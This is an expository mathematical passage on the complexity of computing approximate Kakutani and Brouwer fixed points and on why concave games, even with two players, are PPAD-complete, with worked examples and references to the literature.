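Suppose F(x) is the disc of radius 0.3 around (0.5, 0.5), z = (0.9, 0.5) and δ = 0.01. The point z is 0.1 outside the disc, so the oracle must return a vector. The vector (1, 0) is correct, because no point of the disc has a first coordinate above 0.8.

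The entries of *a* must also have only polynomially many digits. Otherwise an oracle could return numbers so long that a polynomial-time algorithm could not read them.

### The problem in full

The input consists of a circuit that acts as a weak separation oracle for sets F(x) in the cube [0, 1]^d, together with numbers L, η and α. The correspondence should satisfy two conditions:

- F is Hausdorff-Lipschitz, so the Hausdorff distance between F(x) and F(y) is at most L‖x − y‖. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from a point of either set to the other set.
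- Every F(x) contains a ball of radius η.

The output is one of the following:

1. An approximate fixed point, which is a point x together with a point z of F(x) such that ‖x − z‖ ≤ α. With a weak oracle, z may lie slightly outside F(x).
2. A point x at which the volume of F(x) is no larger than that of a ball of radius η.
3. Two points p and q at which the Lipschitz condition fails. The proof consists of w, the approximate projection of q onto F(q), and z, the approximate projection of w onto F(p), with ‖z − w‖ > L‖p − q‖ + Cε. Here ε is the accuracy of the projections and C depends only on d and η.

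The Lipschitz condition excludes maps that jump. In the earlier example with a jump from {1} to {0} at 0.45, every x except 0.45 is more than 0.45 away from F(x). If the jump were at an irrational number, no rational point would be even an approximate fixed point. If F is Hausdorff-Lipschitz with constant L and x* is an exact fixed point, every x within α/(L + 1) of x* is within α of F(x), so the region around x* contains rational approximate fixed points.

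The inner ball makes the sets large enough for an algorithm to find. If F(x) were the single point √2/2, an oracle could answer "too high" or "too low" for every rational number, and an algorithm could never tell whether the set was a point, a tiny interval or empty. A weak oracle would be even less useful, because the deflated set of a single point is empty and the oracle could return any vector.

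The last two outputs keep the problem total, as proofs of non-concavity do for concave games. Convexity needs no such output, because one can define F(x) as the intersection of the half-spaces that the oracle returns. This intersection is always convex, and if it is empty, the second output applies.

### Projecting with an imprecise oracle

The projection of x onto F(x) is the point of F(x) nearest to x, and x is a fixed point exactly when it is its own projection. The first step in proving that the problem is in PPAD is to compute projections with the ellipsoid method, by minimising ‖z − x‖² over F(x). When the oracle confirms that the centre z of the current ellipsoid is nearly in F(x), the method makes a cut that removes only points farther from x than z is. If F(x) is too small to contain a ball of radius η, the method eventually proves this through its cuts.

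Because the oracle makes errors, the method returns a point of the inflated set and guarantees only that this point is nearly as close to x as any point of the deflated set. These two sets can be very different. For example, in a triangle of height 1 and width 0.02, deflating by 0.001 moves the sharp tip back by about 0.1. If x lies just beyond the tip, the computed projection may therefore be far from the true one.

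The inner ball limits this effect. Let F(x) contain the ball of radius η around c, and let y be any point of F(x). Moving y a fraction ε/η of the way towards c gives a point y′. Mixing y in the same proportion with every point of the ball around c gives a ball of radius ε around y′, which lies in F(x) because F(x) is convex. So y′ is in the deflated set, and since the cube has diameter √d, y′ is at most √d·ε/η away from y.

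The squared distance that the method finds therefore exceeds the true minimum by at most a constant times ε, where the constant depends on d and η. If a point of a convex set has a squared distance from x that exceeds the minimum by at most s, the point is within √s of the projection of x. Running the method with ε² instead of ε therefore finds a point within a constant times ε of the projection. This only doubles the number of binary digits, and the running time is polynomial in that number.

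### Colouring the cube

Let p(x) be the computed projection of x onto F(x), and let G(x) = p(x) − x be the displacement. The next step divides the cube into small simplices whose corners form a grid. In two dimensions, it cuts each small square along a diagonal into two triangles. Every grid point x gets one of the colours 0, 1, …, d:

- If some coordinates of G(x) are negative, the colour is the number of the first such coordinate.
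- If none is negative, the colour is 0, unless some xⱼ equals 1. In that case Gⱼ(x) must be 0, since p(x) lies in the cube, and the colour is j.

Colour i never occurs where xᵢ = 0, because the displacement cannot reduce xᵢ there, and colour 0 never occurs where any xᵢ = 1. By Sperner's lemma (1928), every such colouring has a simplex whose d + 1 corners all have different colours.

For example, let F(x) be the square with sides of length 0.2 around the point (0.9 − 0.8x₂, 0.1 + 0.8x₁). It always lies in the unit square and contains a ball of radius 0.1, and L = 0.8. To project a point onto it, one adjusts each coordinate separately. At x = (1/3, 2/3), both coordinates of F(x) range from about 0.267 to 0.467. The first coordinate of x is within this range and the second is 0.2 too large. The displacement is therefore (0, −0.2), and the colour is 2. On a grid with four points per side, the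 colours are as follows, with x₁ increasing from left to right:

```
x₂ = 1      2  1  1  1
x₂ = 2/3    2  2  1  1
x₂ = 1/3    2  0  0  1
x₂ = 0      0  0  0  1
```

If the diagonals run from lower left to upper right, exactly one triangle has all three colours. Its corners are (1/3, 1/3), (2/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3), with colours 0, 1 and 2. Each corner is 0.2 away from its set F(x), and the fixed point (1/2, 1/2) lies on one of the triangle's sides.

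In the two-dimensional proof of the lemma, a door is an edge whose endpoints have colours 0 and 1. A triangle with all three colours has one door, and every other triangle has none or two. On the boundary of the square, only the bottom side can have doors, because the left side has no 1 and the top and right sides have no 0. The bottom side begins with colour 0 and ends with colour 1, so it has an odd number of doors.

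A walk enters the square through a bottom door and leaves each triangle through its other door, if it has one. It ends either in a three-coloured triangle or by leaving the square through another bottom door. Each walk that leaves the square uses two bottom doors. Since the number of bottom doors is odd, at least one walk ends in a three-coloured triangle. In the example, the walk enters between (2/3, 0) and (1, 0), crosses five triangles and stops in the sixth.

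These walks are the lines of an End-of-a-Line graph. An extra row of points below the grid, coloured 0 at its left end and 1 elsewhere, leaves only one door to the outside. This door serves as the known end. Walking with colour 0 always on the left gives each line a direction. In d dimensions, the doors are faces with the colours 0 to d − 1.

### From a many-coloured cell to a fixed point

Suppose a simplex has all the colours, and let v₀ be its corner with colour 0 and vᵢ its corner with colour i. No coordinate of G(v₀) is negative, and Gᵢ(vᵢ) is not positive, so 0 ≤ Gᵢ(v₀) ≤ Gᵢ(v₀) − Gᵢ(vᵢ). If the displacement G changes little between the corners, it is small at v₀, which makes v₀ an approximate fixed point.

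The remaining step is to bound how fast the projection p(x) changes as x and F(x) both change. If only the point being projected moves, its projection moves no farther than the point does, but if the set changes, the projection can move much farther than the set. For example, let q = (0, 1), let K be the segment from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0), and let K′ be the segment from (0, −0.0001) to (0.01, 0). The Hausdorff distance between the segments is only 0.0001, but the point nearest to q is (0, 0) in K and (0.01, 0) in K′, so the projection moves by 0.01.

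Papadimitriou and colleagues bound this effect with a theorem about triangles by Apollonius. Let K and K′ be convex sets at Hausdorff distance h. Let u be the projection of q onto K, and let m be the point of K nearest to the projection of q onto K′. Then m is at most 2h farther from q than u is. The midpoint of u and m lies in K, so it is no closer to q than u. Apollonius's theorem states that

‖q − u‖² + ‖q − m‖² = 2‖q − (u + m)/2‖² + ½‖u − m‖².

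It follows that ‖u − m‖² ≤ 2(‖q − m‖² − ‖q − u‖²), which is at most a constant times h. The projection therefore moves by at most a constant times √h, as in the example with the segments.

If neighbouring grid points are at distance ξ, their sets differ by at most Lξ and the displacement changes by an amount on the order of √(Lξ). To bring this change below α, the grid needs on the order of L/α² points per side, times a polynomial in d. For α = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, each side has more than 2²⁰⁰ points. But each coordinate has only a few hundred binary digits, and a circuit can still compute the colour of any single point quickly.

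The argument uses the Lipschitz condition only at the corners of the simplex found. If v₀ is not an approximate fixed point, some pair of corners violates the condition, and the computed projections prove it. The third output therefore refers to approximate projections rather than the Hausdorff distance, which would be hard to compute. The same proof works for strong oracles and for circuits that return projections directly.

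### A Lipschitz version of Berge's theorem

To apply this result to games and markets, one needs a similar bound for other maximisation problems. Berge's maximum theorem guarantees only upper semicontinuity of the maximisers. Papadimitriou and colleagues prove a quantitative version, which they call the robust Berge theorem. It assumes the following:

- The function f(a, b) is L-Lipschitz.
- For each a, f is μ-strongly concave in b. In particular, its value at the midpoint of b and b′ exceeds the average of f(a, b) and f(a, b′) by at least (μ/8)‖b − b′‖².
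- The sets g(a) are nonempty, convex and compact, and g is Hausdorff-Lipschitz with constant L′.

Let f*(a) be the maximum of f(a, b) over b in g(a), and let g*(a) be the point where f reaches it. Strong concavity makes this point unique. The theorem states that f* is Lipschitz with constant L + LL′. For g*, the proof gives

‖g*(a₁) − g*(a₂)‖ ≤ κ·max(‖a₁ − a₂‖^(1/2), ‖a₁ − a₂‖),

where κ depends on L, L′ and μ. The projection is the case f(a, b) = −‖b − a‖²/2.

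The proof again uses a midpoint. Let c be the point of g(a₁) nearest to g*(a₂). The value f(a₁, c) falls short of the maximum f*(a₁) by at most a constant times ‖a₁ − a₂‖. The midpoint of c and g*(a₁) also lies in g(a₁), so its value cannot exceed the maximum. Strong concavity then gives

‖c − g*(a₁)‖² ≤ (4/μ)(f*(a₁) − f(a₁, c)).

At distances below 1, this therefore gives g* only a Hölder condition with exponent 1/2, although the theorem is described as a Lipschitz version. If a₁ and a₂ are 0.0001 apart, the bound is κ/100, whereas a Lipschitz condition with constant κ would give κ/10,000.

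This is enough for membership in PPAD. To keep the change in g* below α, neighbouring grid points must be within (α/κ)² of each other instead of α/κ, which roughly doubles the number of binary digits in their coordinates. Papadimitriou and colleagues remark that their proof for Kakutani fixed points works with any positive exponent.

In a market, the sets g(a) vary because prices determine which goods each trader can afford. Papadimitriou and colleagues used the Kakutani problem to prove that finding approximate price equilibria is in PPAD for general concave utilities. Membership was previously known only for piecewise-linear utilities. Unlike the linear-OPT-gate of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, the Kakutani problem accepts any convex sets with weak separation oracles, but it yields only approximate solutions.

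### Thickening a Brouwer map

The hardness proof is much shorter. It starts from the Brouwer problem of finding x with ‖x − M(x)‖ ≤ γ, where M maps the cube into itself with Lipschitz constant L. Let F(x) be the ball of radius γ/2 around M(x). The Hausdorff distance between two balls of equal radius is the distance between their centres, so F is Hausdorff-Lipschitz with the same constant L. Each set contains a ball of radius γ/2 because it is one. A separation oracle only has to compute M(x) and compare the distance from the query point z to M(x) with γ/2.

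If x is within γ/2 of F(x), it is within γ of M(x), so an approximate Kakutani fixed point with α = γ/2 solves the Brouwer problem. The published proof does not address the case where M(x) lies near the surface of the cube and part of the ball sticks out. Shifting the ball's centre from M(x) a fraction t = γ/(2√d) of the way towards the centre of the cube, and reducing the radius to t/2, fixes this. The balls then fit inside the cube, and x is still within γ of M(x).

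Under the stated conditions, p(x) is a continuous function with the same fixed points as F, so allowing set values makes the Kakutani problem no harder than Brouwer's. Thickening, the other direction of the proof, shows that it makes the problem no easier. However, the problem excludes jumps, which were the reason for using Kakutani's theorem. To apply it to a game like matching pennies, one must first replace the best responses with a correspondence that changes gradually.

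### Dimension and accuracy

How hard it is to find a fixed point depends on the number of variables d and the accuracy α. Bisection works for one variable. For two or more, one can search a grid, since every point within α/(L + 1) of a fixed point is accurate enough, where L is the Lipschitz constant. For L = 1 and α = 0.01, the grid needs about 20,000 points in two dimensions but about 10⁵³ in 20 dimensions.

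| Variables | Accuracy α | Approximate Brouwer and Kakutani fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| One | Exponentially small | Polynomial time, by bisection |
| Fixed number, at least two | One over a polynomial | Polynomial time, by grid search, if L is at most polynomial |
| Fixed number, at least two | Exponentially small | PPAD-complete |
| Growing with the input | One over a polynomial | PPAD-complete |
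| Growing with the input | Constant | PPAD-complete |

The paths that represent an End-of-a-Line graph may have to cross in the plane, and hardness in two dimensions stayed open for about fifteen years after the proof for three. Chen and Deng proved in *On the Complexity of 2D Discrete Fixed Point Problem* (2006) that the two-dimensional problem is also PPAD-complete. Where two paths cross, each can continue along the other's route. This changes which ends are connected but does not move them, and any end counts as a solution.

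Finding the particular three-coloured triangle where the walk from the known door stops is harder still. *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions* (2015) proves that it is PSPACE-complete, like following a Lemke-Howson path.

With many variables, hardness no longer requires tiny cells. In *Computing Nash Equilibria* (2006), Chen, Deng and Teng prove hardness for bimatrix games using a folded cube whose sides stay at length 7.

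For constant accuracy, Papadimitriou and colleagues use a map M in which each coordinate of M(x) is either the constant 1 or the difference of two coordinates of x, replaced by 0 if it is negative. For example, if M₁(x) = 1 and M₂(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the only fixed point is (1, 1/2). With n such coordinates, it is PPAD-complete to find an x for which each coordinate of M(x) is within a certain constant c of the same coordinate of x. Any x within Euclidean distance c of M(x) also meets this requirement, so finding one is at least as hard.

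### How many evaluations a search needs

Lower bounds that do not assume PPAD is hard are known for algorithms that can evaluate the map but cannot inspect its circuit. Michael Hirsch and Stephen Vavasis proved the first ones in *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points* (1987), showing that any such algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of steps exponential in both the digits of accuracy and the number of variables. This applies to Scarf's method. It does not contradict Scarf's suggestion that the method's typical running time was polynomial in the number of variables, because the bound concerns the worst case.

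Later bounds concern a d-dimensional grid with n points per side, where n corresponds to 1/α. Each point is labelled with either a step along one of the axes or a zero, and neighbouring points never have opposite steps. The task is to find a zero. Work by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis in 1989 implied that n^d queries are enough, up to a constant factor, and that n^(d−2) are necessary. For d = 2, their upper and lower bounds matched and were proportional to n.

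In 2008, Chen and Deng closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the number of queries needed to find a Brouwer fixed point in every fixed dimension d ≥ 2 (*Matching Algorithmic Bounds for Finding a Brouwer Fixed Point*). On a grid with n points per side, this number grows like n^(d−1), and 7n^(d−1) queries are always enough when n > 48d. For a two-dimensional grid with 1,000 points per side, that is at most 7,000 queries, whereas querying every point would take a million.

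Their algorithm repeatedly cuts the grid in two, queries every point on the cut and keeps a part that must contain a solution, which it identifies by counting doors. In the coloured example, the line x₁ = 2/3 has the colours 0, 0, 1, 1 from bottom to top, so it has one door. The part to its right has two doors on its boundary, including the one on the bottom side. The part to its left has one, which is an odd number, so it contains a three-coloured triangle. For the lower bound, Chen and Deng hide a long path in the grid so that its far end is the only zero, and show that an opponent can keep extending the path away from the points already queried.

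*Paths Beyond Local Search* proves a nearly matching lower bound for randomised algorithms, so random choices hardly help. But for local search on the same grid, randomness reduces the number of queries from about n^(d−1) to about n^(d/2). Randomised algorithms therefore need more queries to find fixed points than local optima when d ≥ 3.

An algorithm that sends its queries in a few large batches needs more of them. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) shows that with k rounds of simultaneous queries, the number required is of the order of

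(1/α)^((d^(k+1) − d^k)/(d^k − 1)).

In two dimensions, the exponent is 2 for a single round, which amounts to querying the whole grid. It falls to 4/3 with two rounds and 8/7 with three, and with more rounds it approaches 1, the exponent for queries made one at a time.

A similar obstacle arises when one person knows a function f, another knows a function g, and they want an approximate fixed point of the combined map g(f(x)). *On Communication Complexity of Fixed Point Computation* (2019) proves that, in the worst case, problems of this kind require the two to exchange a number of bits exponential in the dimension.

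The query bounds also apply to Kakutani fixed points. When F(x) is a ball around M(x), one evaluation of M is enough to answer any query to the separation oracle at x, so an algorithm that needed few oracle calls would also find Brouwer fixed points with few evaluations. The bounds hold for general Lipschitz maps, but if L < 1, M is a contraction and iterating it converges quickly to its fixed point.

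## Concave games are PPAD-complete, even with two players, 2022-2023

In matching pennies, the set of near-best responses changes gradually even though the best response jumps. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability 0.5025, the matcher's only best response is always to show heads, but any other choice lowers the matcher's expected payoff by at most 0.01. The choices within 0.01 of the best payoff narrow to showing heads with probability 0.5 to 1 when the mismatcher's probability is 0.505, and 0.75 to 1 when it is 0.51. Papadimitriou and colleagues applied this idea to all players at once, which turns a concave game into a Kakutani problem and puts it in PPAD. They also proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even with two players.

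### ConcaveGames and StronglyConcaveGames

The general search problem, ConcaveGames, takes as input a circuit for each player's payoff and a weak separation oracle for the set S of permitted joint choices. As in Rosen's model, the choices open to one player may depend on what the others choose. The input also includes a Lipschitz constant for the payoffs, the radius of a ball that fits inside S, and two tolerances, ε and η.

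StronglyConcaveGames is a restricted version in which S is a box and the payoffs are explicit polynomials of bounded degree, each strongly concave in the player's own choice. Every player then has a unique best response, and no part of the input is given as a circuit.

A solution to ConcaveGames is an (ε, η)-approximate equilibrium. This is a joint choice within distance η of S from which no player can gain more than ε by a deviation that puts the joint choice inside S and at least η from its boundary. An algorithm may instead prove that the input breaks a promise, for example by showing that a payoff is not concave.

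The tolerance η is necessary because a weak oracle cannot determine exactly which deviations are available to a player. Suppose S is the disc of radius 0.3 around (0.5, 0.5). If player 2 chooses 0.8, player 1 must choose 0.5, but if player 2 chooses 0.7999, player 1 may choose anything within about 0.0077 of 0.5. An oracle that can err by 0.0001 cannot distinguish these two cases.

The definition is easier to satisfy near the boundary of S. If S is the unit square and player 2 chooses 1, every deviation by player 1 leaves the joint choice on the boundary, so the definition ignores all of them. This is not a problem for a box, because the algorithm has an exact description of the box and can set η to zero.

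### Why the problem is in PPAD

Rosen's function φ(x, y) adds up the payoffs that the players would get by switching, each alone, from xᵢ to yᵢ. Let d be the total number of coordinates, and scale the choices so that S lies in the cube [0, 1]^d. For a small γ > 0, define

φ_γ(x, y) = φ(x, y) − γ‖y‖².

The penalty makes φ_γ strongly concave in y. Let F(x) be the set of all y in S for which φ_γ(x, y) is within ε of its maximum over S. This set is convex because φ_γ is concave in y. Applying the Kakutani result requires a separation oracle for F(x), a ball inside F(x), and a bound on how fast F(x) changes with x.

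Given x and a query point z, the oracle for F(x) works as follows:

1. Ask the oracle for S about z. If it returns a separating vector, return the same vector.
2. Otherwise, use the ellipsoid method to approximate the maximum of φ_γ(x, y) over y in S.
3. If φ_γ(x, z) is within ε of this value, confirm that z is in F(x).
4. If not, compute a slope g of φ_γ(x, ·) at z and return −g, scaled so that its largest entry has absolute value 1.

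The last answer is correct because a concave function lies below its tangents and every y in F(x) has a higher value than z, so g·(y − z) ≥ 0. The oracle is weak because step 2 finds the maximum only approximately. The number of steps the ellipsoid method needs is known in advance, so a polynomial-size circuit can carry out the whole procedure.

To show that F(x) contains a ball, let S contain a ball of radius r around a point c, and let Λ be a Lipschitz constant of φ and φ_γ. Let z be the point a fraction t of the way from the maximiser of φ_γ(x, ·) to c. By convexity, S contains the ball of radius tr around z. Every point of this ball is within t(√d + r) of the maximiser, so its value is at most Λt(√d + r) below the maximum. With t = ε/(Λ(√d + r)), the ball lies in F(x).

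Papadimitriou and colleagues bound the movement of F(x) with their robust Berge theorem, which requires strong concavity and is the reason for the penalty. A direct argument also works for near-maximisers. Suppose x moves by a distance δ to x′. The value of any y in F(x) and the maximum each change by at most Λδ, so at x′ the value of y is at most ε + 2Λδ below the maximum. By concavity, moving y a fraction s = 2Λδ/(ε + 2Λδ) of the way towards the maximiser at x′ reduces this shortfall to at most ε, so the new point is in F(x′). Its distance from y is at most s√d, which is less than (2Λ√d/ε)δ. F is therefore Hausdorff-Lipschitz with constant 2Λ√d/ε. This constant may be large, but it has polynomially many digits.

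The Kakutani result now gives a point x and a point z of F(x) with ‖x − z‖ ≤ α. For every y in S,

φ(x, x) ≥ φ(x, z) − Λα ≥ φ(x, y) − ε − γd − Λα.

The second inequality holds because z is within ε of the maximum of φ_γ and the penalty is at most γd. With γ = ε/d and α = ε/Λ, the three losses add up to 3ε. If y differs from x only in player i's choice, φ(x, y) − φ(x, x) equals player i's gain from deviating. So x is a 3ε-approximate equilibrium, and the reduction can start from ε/3 instead of ε. With a weak oracle for S, x may lie slightly outside S, within the tolerance η.

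The penalty changes the game very little. In the two-firm game, with outputs from 0 to 6 and γ = 0.01, x is the maximiser of φ_γ(x, ·) when both firms produce 12/3.02 units, about 3.97 instead of 4. Each firm could then gain only about 0.0016 by deviating in the original game. The direct argument for the movement of F doesn't use strong concavity, so the proof also works without the penalty, giving a 2ε-approximate equilibrium.

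### Payoffs with kinks

If the payoffs have Lipschitz gradients, Brouwer's theorem gives a shorter proof. Let g(x) be the pseudo-gradient, and map x to the point of S nearest to x + g(x). A fixed point of this map solves the variational inequality and is therefore an equilibrium.

At a kink in the payoff, the slope jumps and so does this map. Suppose player 1 wants to be close to player 2 and receives −|x₁ − x₂|. The slope in x₁ is 1 when x₁ < x₂ and −1 when x₁ > x₂. But the choices within ε of the best payoff form the interval from x₂ − ε to x₂ + ε, which moves exactly as far as x₂ does. The oracle for F(x) needs only one supporting slope at each point, and a concave function has one even at a kink. The proof by Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore covers payoffs that are Lipschitz but not smooth, such as the profit of a firm that pays a higher tax rate above some threshold.

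### Multilinear games in 2016

An earlier membership result, in *Multilinear Games* (Chan, Jiang and colleagues, 2016), covered games in which payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy. The paper studies games with too many pure strategies to list. For example, a guard who can protect 10 of 100 targets has about 17 trillion pure strategies. But the payoffs depend only on the probability with which the guard protects each target. Each probability is between 0 and 1 and all 100 add up to 10, so the possible lists of probabilities form a polytope with a short description. From any point of the polytope, an algorithm can recover a mixed strategy that uses at most 101 of the pure strategies.

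Chan and colleagues used Geanakoplos's map, in which each player maximises their payoff minus the squared distance moved. For a linear payoff with slope vector g, the map moves player i from xᵢ to the point of their polytope nearest to xᵢ + g/2. Convex quadratic programming computes this projection in polynomial time, and projecting two points never moves them farther apart. The equilibria are therefore fixed points of a well-behaved Brouwer map.

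The proof assumes one subroutine that computes the gradient of a player's payoff and another that maximises a linear function over a player's polytope. The proof applies to traffic networks and to card games described by their sequences of moves, but not to the two-firm game, because each firm's payoff contains the square of its own output.

### Imitation games

The hardness proof uses an imitation game, in which one player, the imitator, tries to match the action of the other, the mover. Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky defined the finite version in 2005, according to *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria* (2023). In that version, both players have the same list of actions.

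McLennan and Tourky used these games to prove Kakutani's theorem. Their proof builds up a list of points and selects a point yⱼ in F(xⱼ) for each point xⱼ on the list. When the list is x₁, …, xₘ, the mover and the imitator each pick a point from it. If the mover picks xᵢ and the imitator picks xⱼ, the mover receives −‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖², and the imitator receives 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.

At an equilibrium, the mover's expected payoff is highest at the points of the list nearest to ȳ, the average of the yⱼ weighted by the imitator's probabilities. The mover therefore uses only these points, and the imitator uses only points that the mover uses. So ȳ is a weighted average of selected points yⱼ whose xⱼ are as close to ȳ as any point of the list. The procedure then adds ȳ to the list and repeats. Because the set is compact, the new points have a limit point, and near any limit point the relevant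 xⱼ come arbitrarily close to ȳ. Since F has a closed graph and convex values, every limit point is a fixed point.

The Lemke-Howson algorithm finds an equilibrium of each of these games, so the proof also gives a procedure for approximating fixed points. *From Imitation Games to Kakutani*, by McLennan and Tourky, presents this procedure as a new family of algorithms with advantages over methods that cut the space into simplices.

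Finite imitation games are as hard as bimatrix games in general. In *Imitation games and computation*, McLennan and Tourky (2010) explain how to turn any two-player finite game into an imitation game with corresponding equilibria. The correspondence is especially simple for symmetric games, where the players have payoff matrices S and Sᵀ. As *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2014) describes, the symmetric equilibria of (S, Sᵀ) correspond to the imitator's equilibrium strategies in the game (S, I), where I is the identity matrix. The imitator's strategy y gives a symmetric equilibrium because the imitator uses only actions that the mover uses, and the mover uses only best responses to y, which makes y a best response to itself.

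If the players instead choose points in a cube, the same idea turns a Brouwer problem directly into a game. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) lists several hardness proofs that build on this version. When the final game has to be finite, these proofs must then replace the cube with a list of actions, but a concave game doesn't need this step because its players can choose any point in the cube.

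### Circuits with two kinds of gate

Papadimitriou and colleagues start from generalised circuits, which can contain loops and remain hard even when every gate may err by a constant amount. Rubinstein (2015) proved this hardness in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, using a fairly long list of gates. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021) showed that two kinds of gate are enough, one that returns 1 and one that returns max(0, a − b).

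Some short combinations of these gates indicate why so few suffice:

- The complement 1 − a subtracts a from the constant 1.
- A sum capped at 1 is 1 − max(0, (1 − a) − b), and adding a copy of a to a gives 2a, capped at 1.
- If h feeds back into its own gate as h = max(0, a − h), the only solution is h = a/2.
- Doubling max(0, a − b) ten times gives 1 whenever a exceeds b by at least 1/1024, so it approximates a comparison.

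Each combination uses a fixed number of gates and multiplies the errors by at most a constant. The problem therefore stays hard for a smaller constant error.

Let Mᵢ(x) be the value that gate i should return when x in [0, 1]ⁿ lists the values of all n gates. For some constant c > 0, it is PPAD-hard to find an approximate fixed point of M, meaning an x with |xᵢ − Mᵢ(x)| ≤ c for every i.

### Replacing the corner with a polynomial

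StronglyConcaveGames requires polynomials, but max(0, t) is not a polynomial because it has a corner at 0. The gates may err by a constant, so we can replace max(0, t) with a polynomial p(t) that differs from it by at most c/2 for t between −1 and 1. The degree of p depends only on c, not on the size of the circuit.

Bernstein polynomials, a classical tool of approximation theory, work here. They are weighted averages of a function's values at evenly spaced points. For max(0, t) on [−1, 1], with s = (1 + t)/2, the Bernstein polynomial of degree 4 is

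2s³ − s⁴.

The polynomial is furthest from max(0, t) at t = 0, where it equals 0.1875 instead of 0. At degree 100, the largest error is about 0.04, and this error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the degree. These polynomials stay between 0 and 1, and their slope is never more than 1.

Let M̃ be the map M with every max(0, xⱼ − xₖ) replaced by p(xⱼ − xₖ). Each coordinate of M̃ is a polynomial in at most two variables, with a constant number of terms. The replacement is needed only to make the payoffs polynomials. With the original M, the payoffs in the next step would have piecewise-linear slopes, so finding even an exact equilibrium of the resulting game would be in PPAD, by the theorem of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues.

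### The two-player game

Player 1 chooses x₁ and player 2 chooses x₂, both from [0, 1]ⁿ. Their payoffs are

−‖x₁ − M̃(x₂)‖² and −‖x₂ − x₁‖².

These are the payoffs that make exact equilibria FIXP-hard for two players, with M̃ in place of a FIXP circuit. Each payoff is a constant-degree polynomial that is strongly concave in the player's own choice. Player 1's unique best response is M̃(x₂), player 2's is x₁, and each gives a payoff of 0.

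In an ε-approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by switching to the best response. Therefore ‖x₁ − M̃(x₂)‖² ≤ ε and ‖x₂ − x₁‖² ≤ ε. By the triangle inequality,

‖x₂ − M̃(x₂)‖ ≤ 2√ε.

If ε = c²/16, the right-hand side is c/2. Every coordinate of x₂ is then within c/2 of the same coordinate of M̃(x₂), which is within c/2 of that coordinate of M(x₂). So x₂ satisfies every gate of the circuit with error at most c. An algorithm that finds c²/16-approximate equilibria of such games would solve the circuit problem and thus every problem in PPAD. StronglyConcaveGames is a special case of ConcaveGames, so both problems are PPAD-complete.

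For a one-dimensional example, let M(x) = 1 − x/2, which is already a polynomial and needs no replacement. In equilibrium, both players choose the same x, with x = 1 − x/2, so x = 2/3. In an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.0001, player 1 is within 0.01 of 1 − x₂/2 and player 2 is within 0.01 of player 1, so x₂ and M(x₂) differ by at most 0.02. This difference is 1.5 times the distance from x₂ to 2/3, so x₂ is within about 0.0133 of 2/3.

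The accuracy c²/16 is constant only for the unnormalized payoffs. A squared distance in [0, 1]ⁿ can be as large as n, so these payoffs lie between −n and 0. Dividing by n and adding 1 brings them to the usual scale from 0 to 1 and changes the accuracy to c²/(16n), which shrinks as the circuit grows. On the usual scale, the theorem proves hardness at inverse-polynomial accuracy, not at constant accuracy.

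### The difficulty lies in the interaction

Each player in the imitation game has an easy optimisation problem, since the best response is a single point given by a short formula. The two best responses together can still encode an arbitrary circuit, because strong concavity restricts only how a player's payoff depends on that player's own choice, and the circuit enters through the other player's choice.

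The negated pseudo-gradient shows the same division. For the original form of the game with a smooth map M, it is

G(x₁, x₂) = (2(x₁ − M(x₂)), 2(x₂ − x₁)).

The one-dimensional map M(x) = 3x² − 2x³, whose fixed points on [0, 1] are 0, 1/2 and 1, gives a game that is not monotone. At (0.5, 0.5), G is (0, 0). At (0.6, 0.6), M(0.6) is 0.648, so G is (−0.096, 0). Monotonicity requires the inner product of the change in G and the change in position to be nonnegative, but here it is (−0.096)(0.1) + 0·(0.1) = −0.0096. Rescaling the payoffs cannot make the game monotone, because the equilibria of a monotone game form a convex set and this game has exactly three equilibria, which do not.

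In n dimensions, let D(x₂) be the matrix of partial derivatives of M. The Jacobian of G consists of the four blocks

```
  2I   −2D
 −2I    2I
```

The diagonal blocks 2I come from the players' own concavity, and the other two blocks come from their influence on each other. The game is monotone exactly when I + D never stretches a vector by more than a factor of 2. This holds whenever M never increases the distance between two points, as with M(x) = 1 − x/2. The polynomial-time methods for monotone games therefore solve the game with that M.

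Finding fixed points is hard even for maps that increase distances only slightly. *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2026) uses a version of the circuit theorem in which the only gates are capped addition and complement, and each wire feeds at most two gates. If Bernstein polynomials replace the corners, every row and every column of D has at most two non-zero entries, none larger than 1 in absolute value, so D stretches vectors by at most a factor of 2.

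Averaging lowers this factor further. For 0 < t < 1, the map (1 − t)x + tM̃(x) has the same fixed points as M̃ but increases distances by at most a factor of 1 + t. If this map moves a point by tc/2, M̃ moves it by c/2, so the hardness proof still works if ε is t²c²/16. For t = 0.01, that is 10,000 times smaller than before but still a constant. So in absolute terms, finding an approximate equilibrium of these two-player games takes polynomial time if the map never increases distances, and is PPAD-hard if it may increase them by any fixed factor above 1.

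### Comparison with bimatrix games

Every bimatrix game is a concave game, so two-player concave games were known to be PPAD-hard long before 2022. Chen and colleagues proved hardness for bimatrix games with n actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, for equilibria in which every action a player uses has an expected payoff within 1/n⁶ of the best action's. Their proof is much longer than the one using the imitation game, because it has to turn the circuit's numbers into probabilities and its gates into small games. In the imitation game, a single choice can contain all the wires' values, and the payoff function can apply every gate to them directly.

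Subtracting γ‖xᵢ‖² from player i's payoff in a bimatrix game also makes best responses unique. *Lipschitz Continuity and Approximate Equilibria* (2015) studies "penalty games" like this, in which a player receives the payoff of a finite game minus a penalty. Since ‖xᵢ‖² is at most 1 for a mixed strategy, an ε-approximate equilibrium of the new game is an (ε + γ)-approximate equilibrium of the original. The new game is therefore still PPAD-hard if γ is one over a suitable polynomial, and it is strongly concave with quadratic payoffs.

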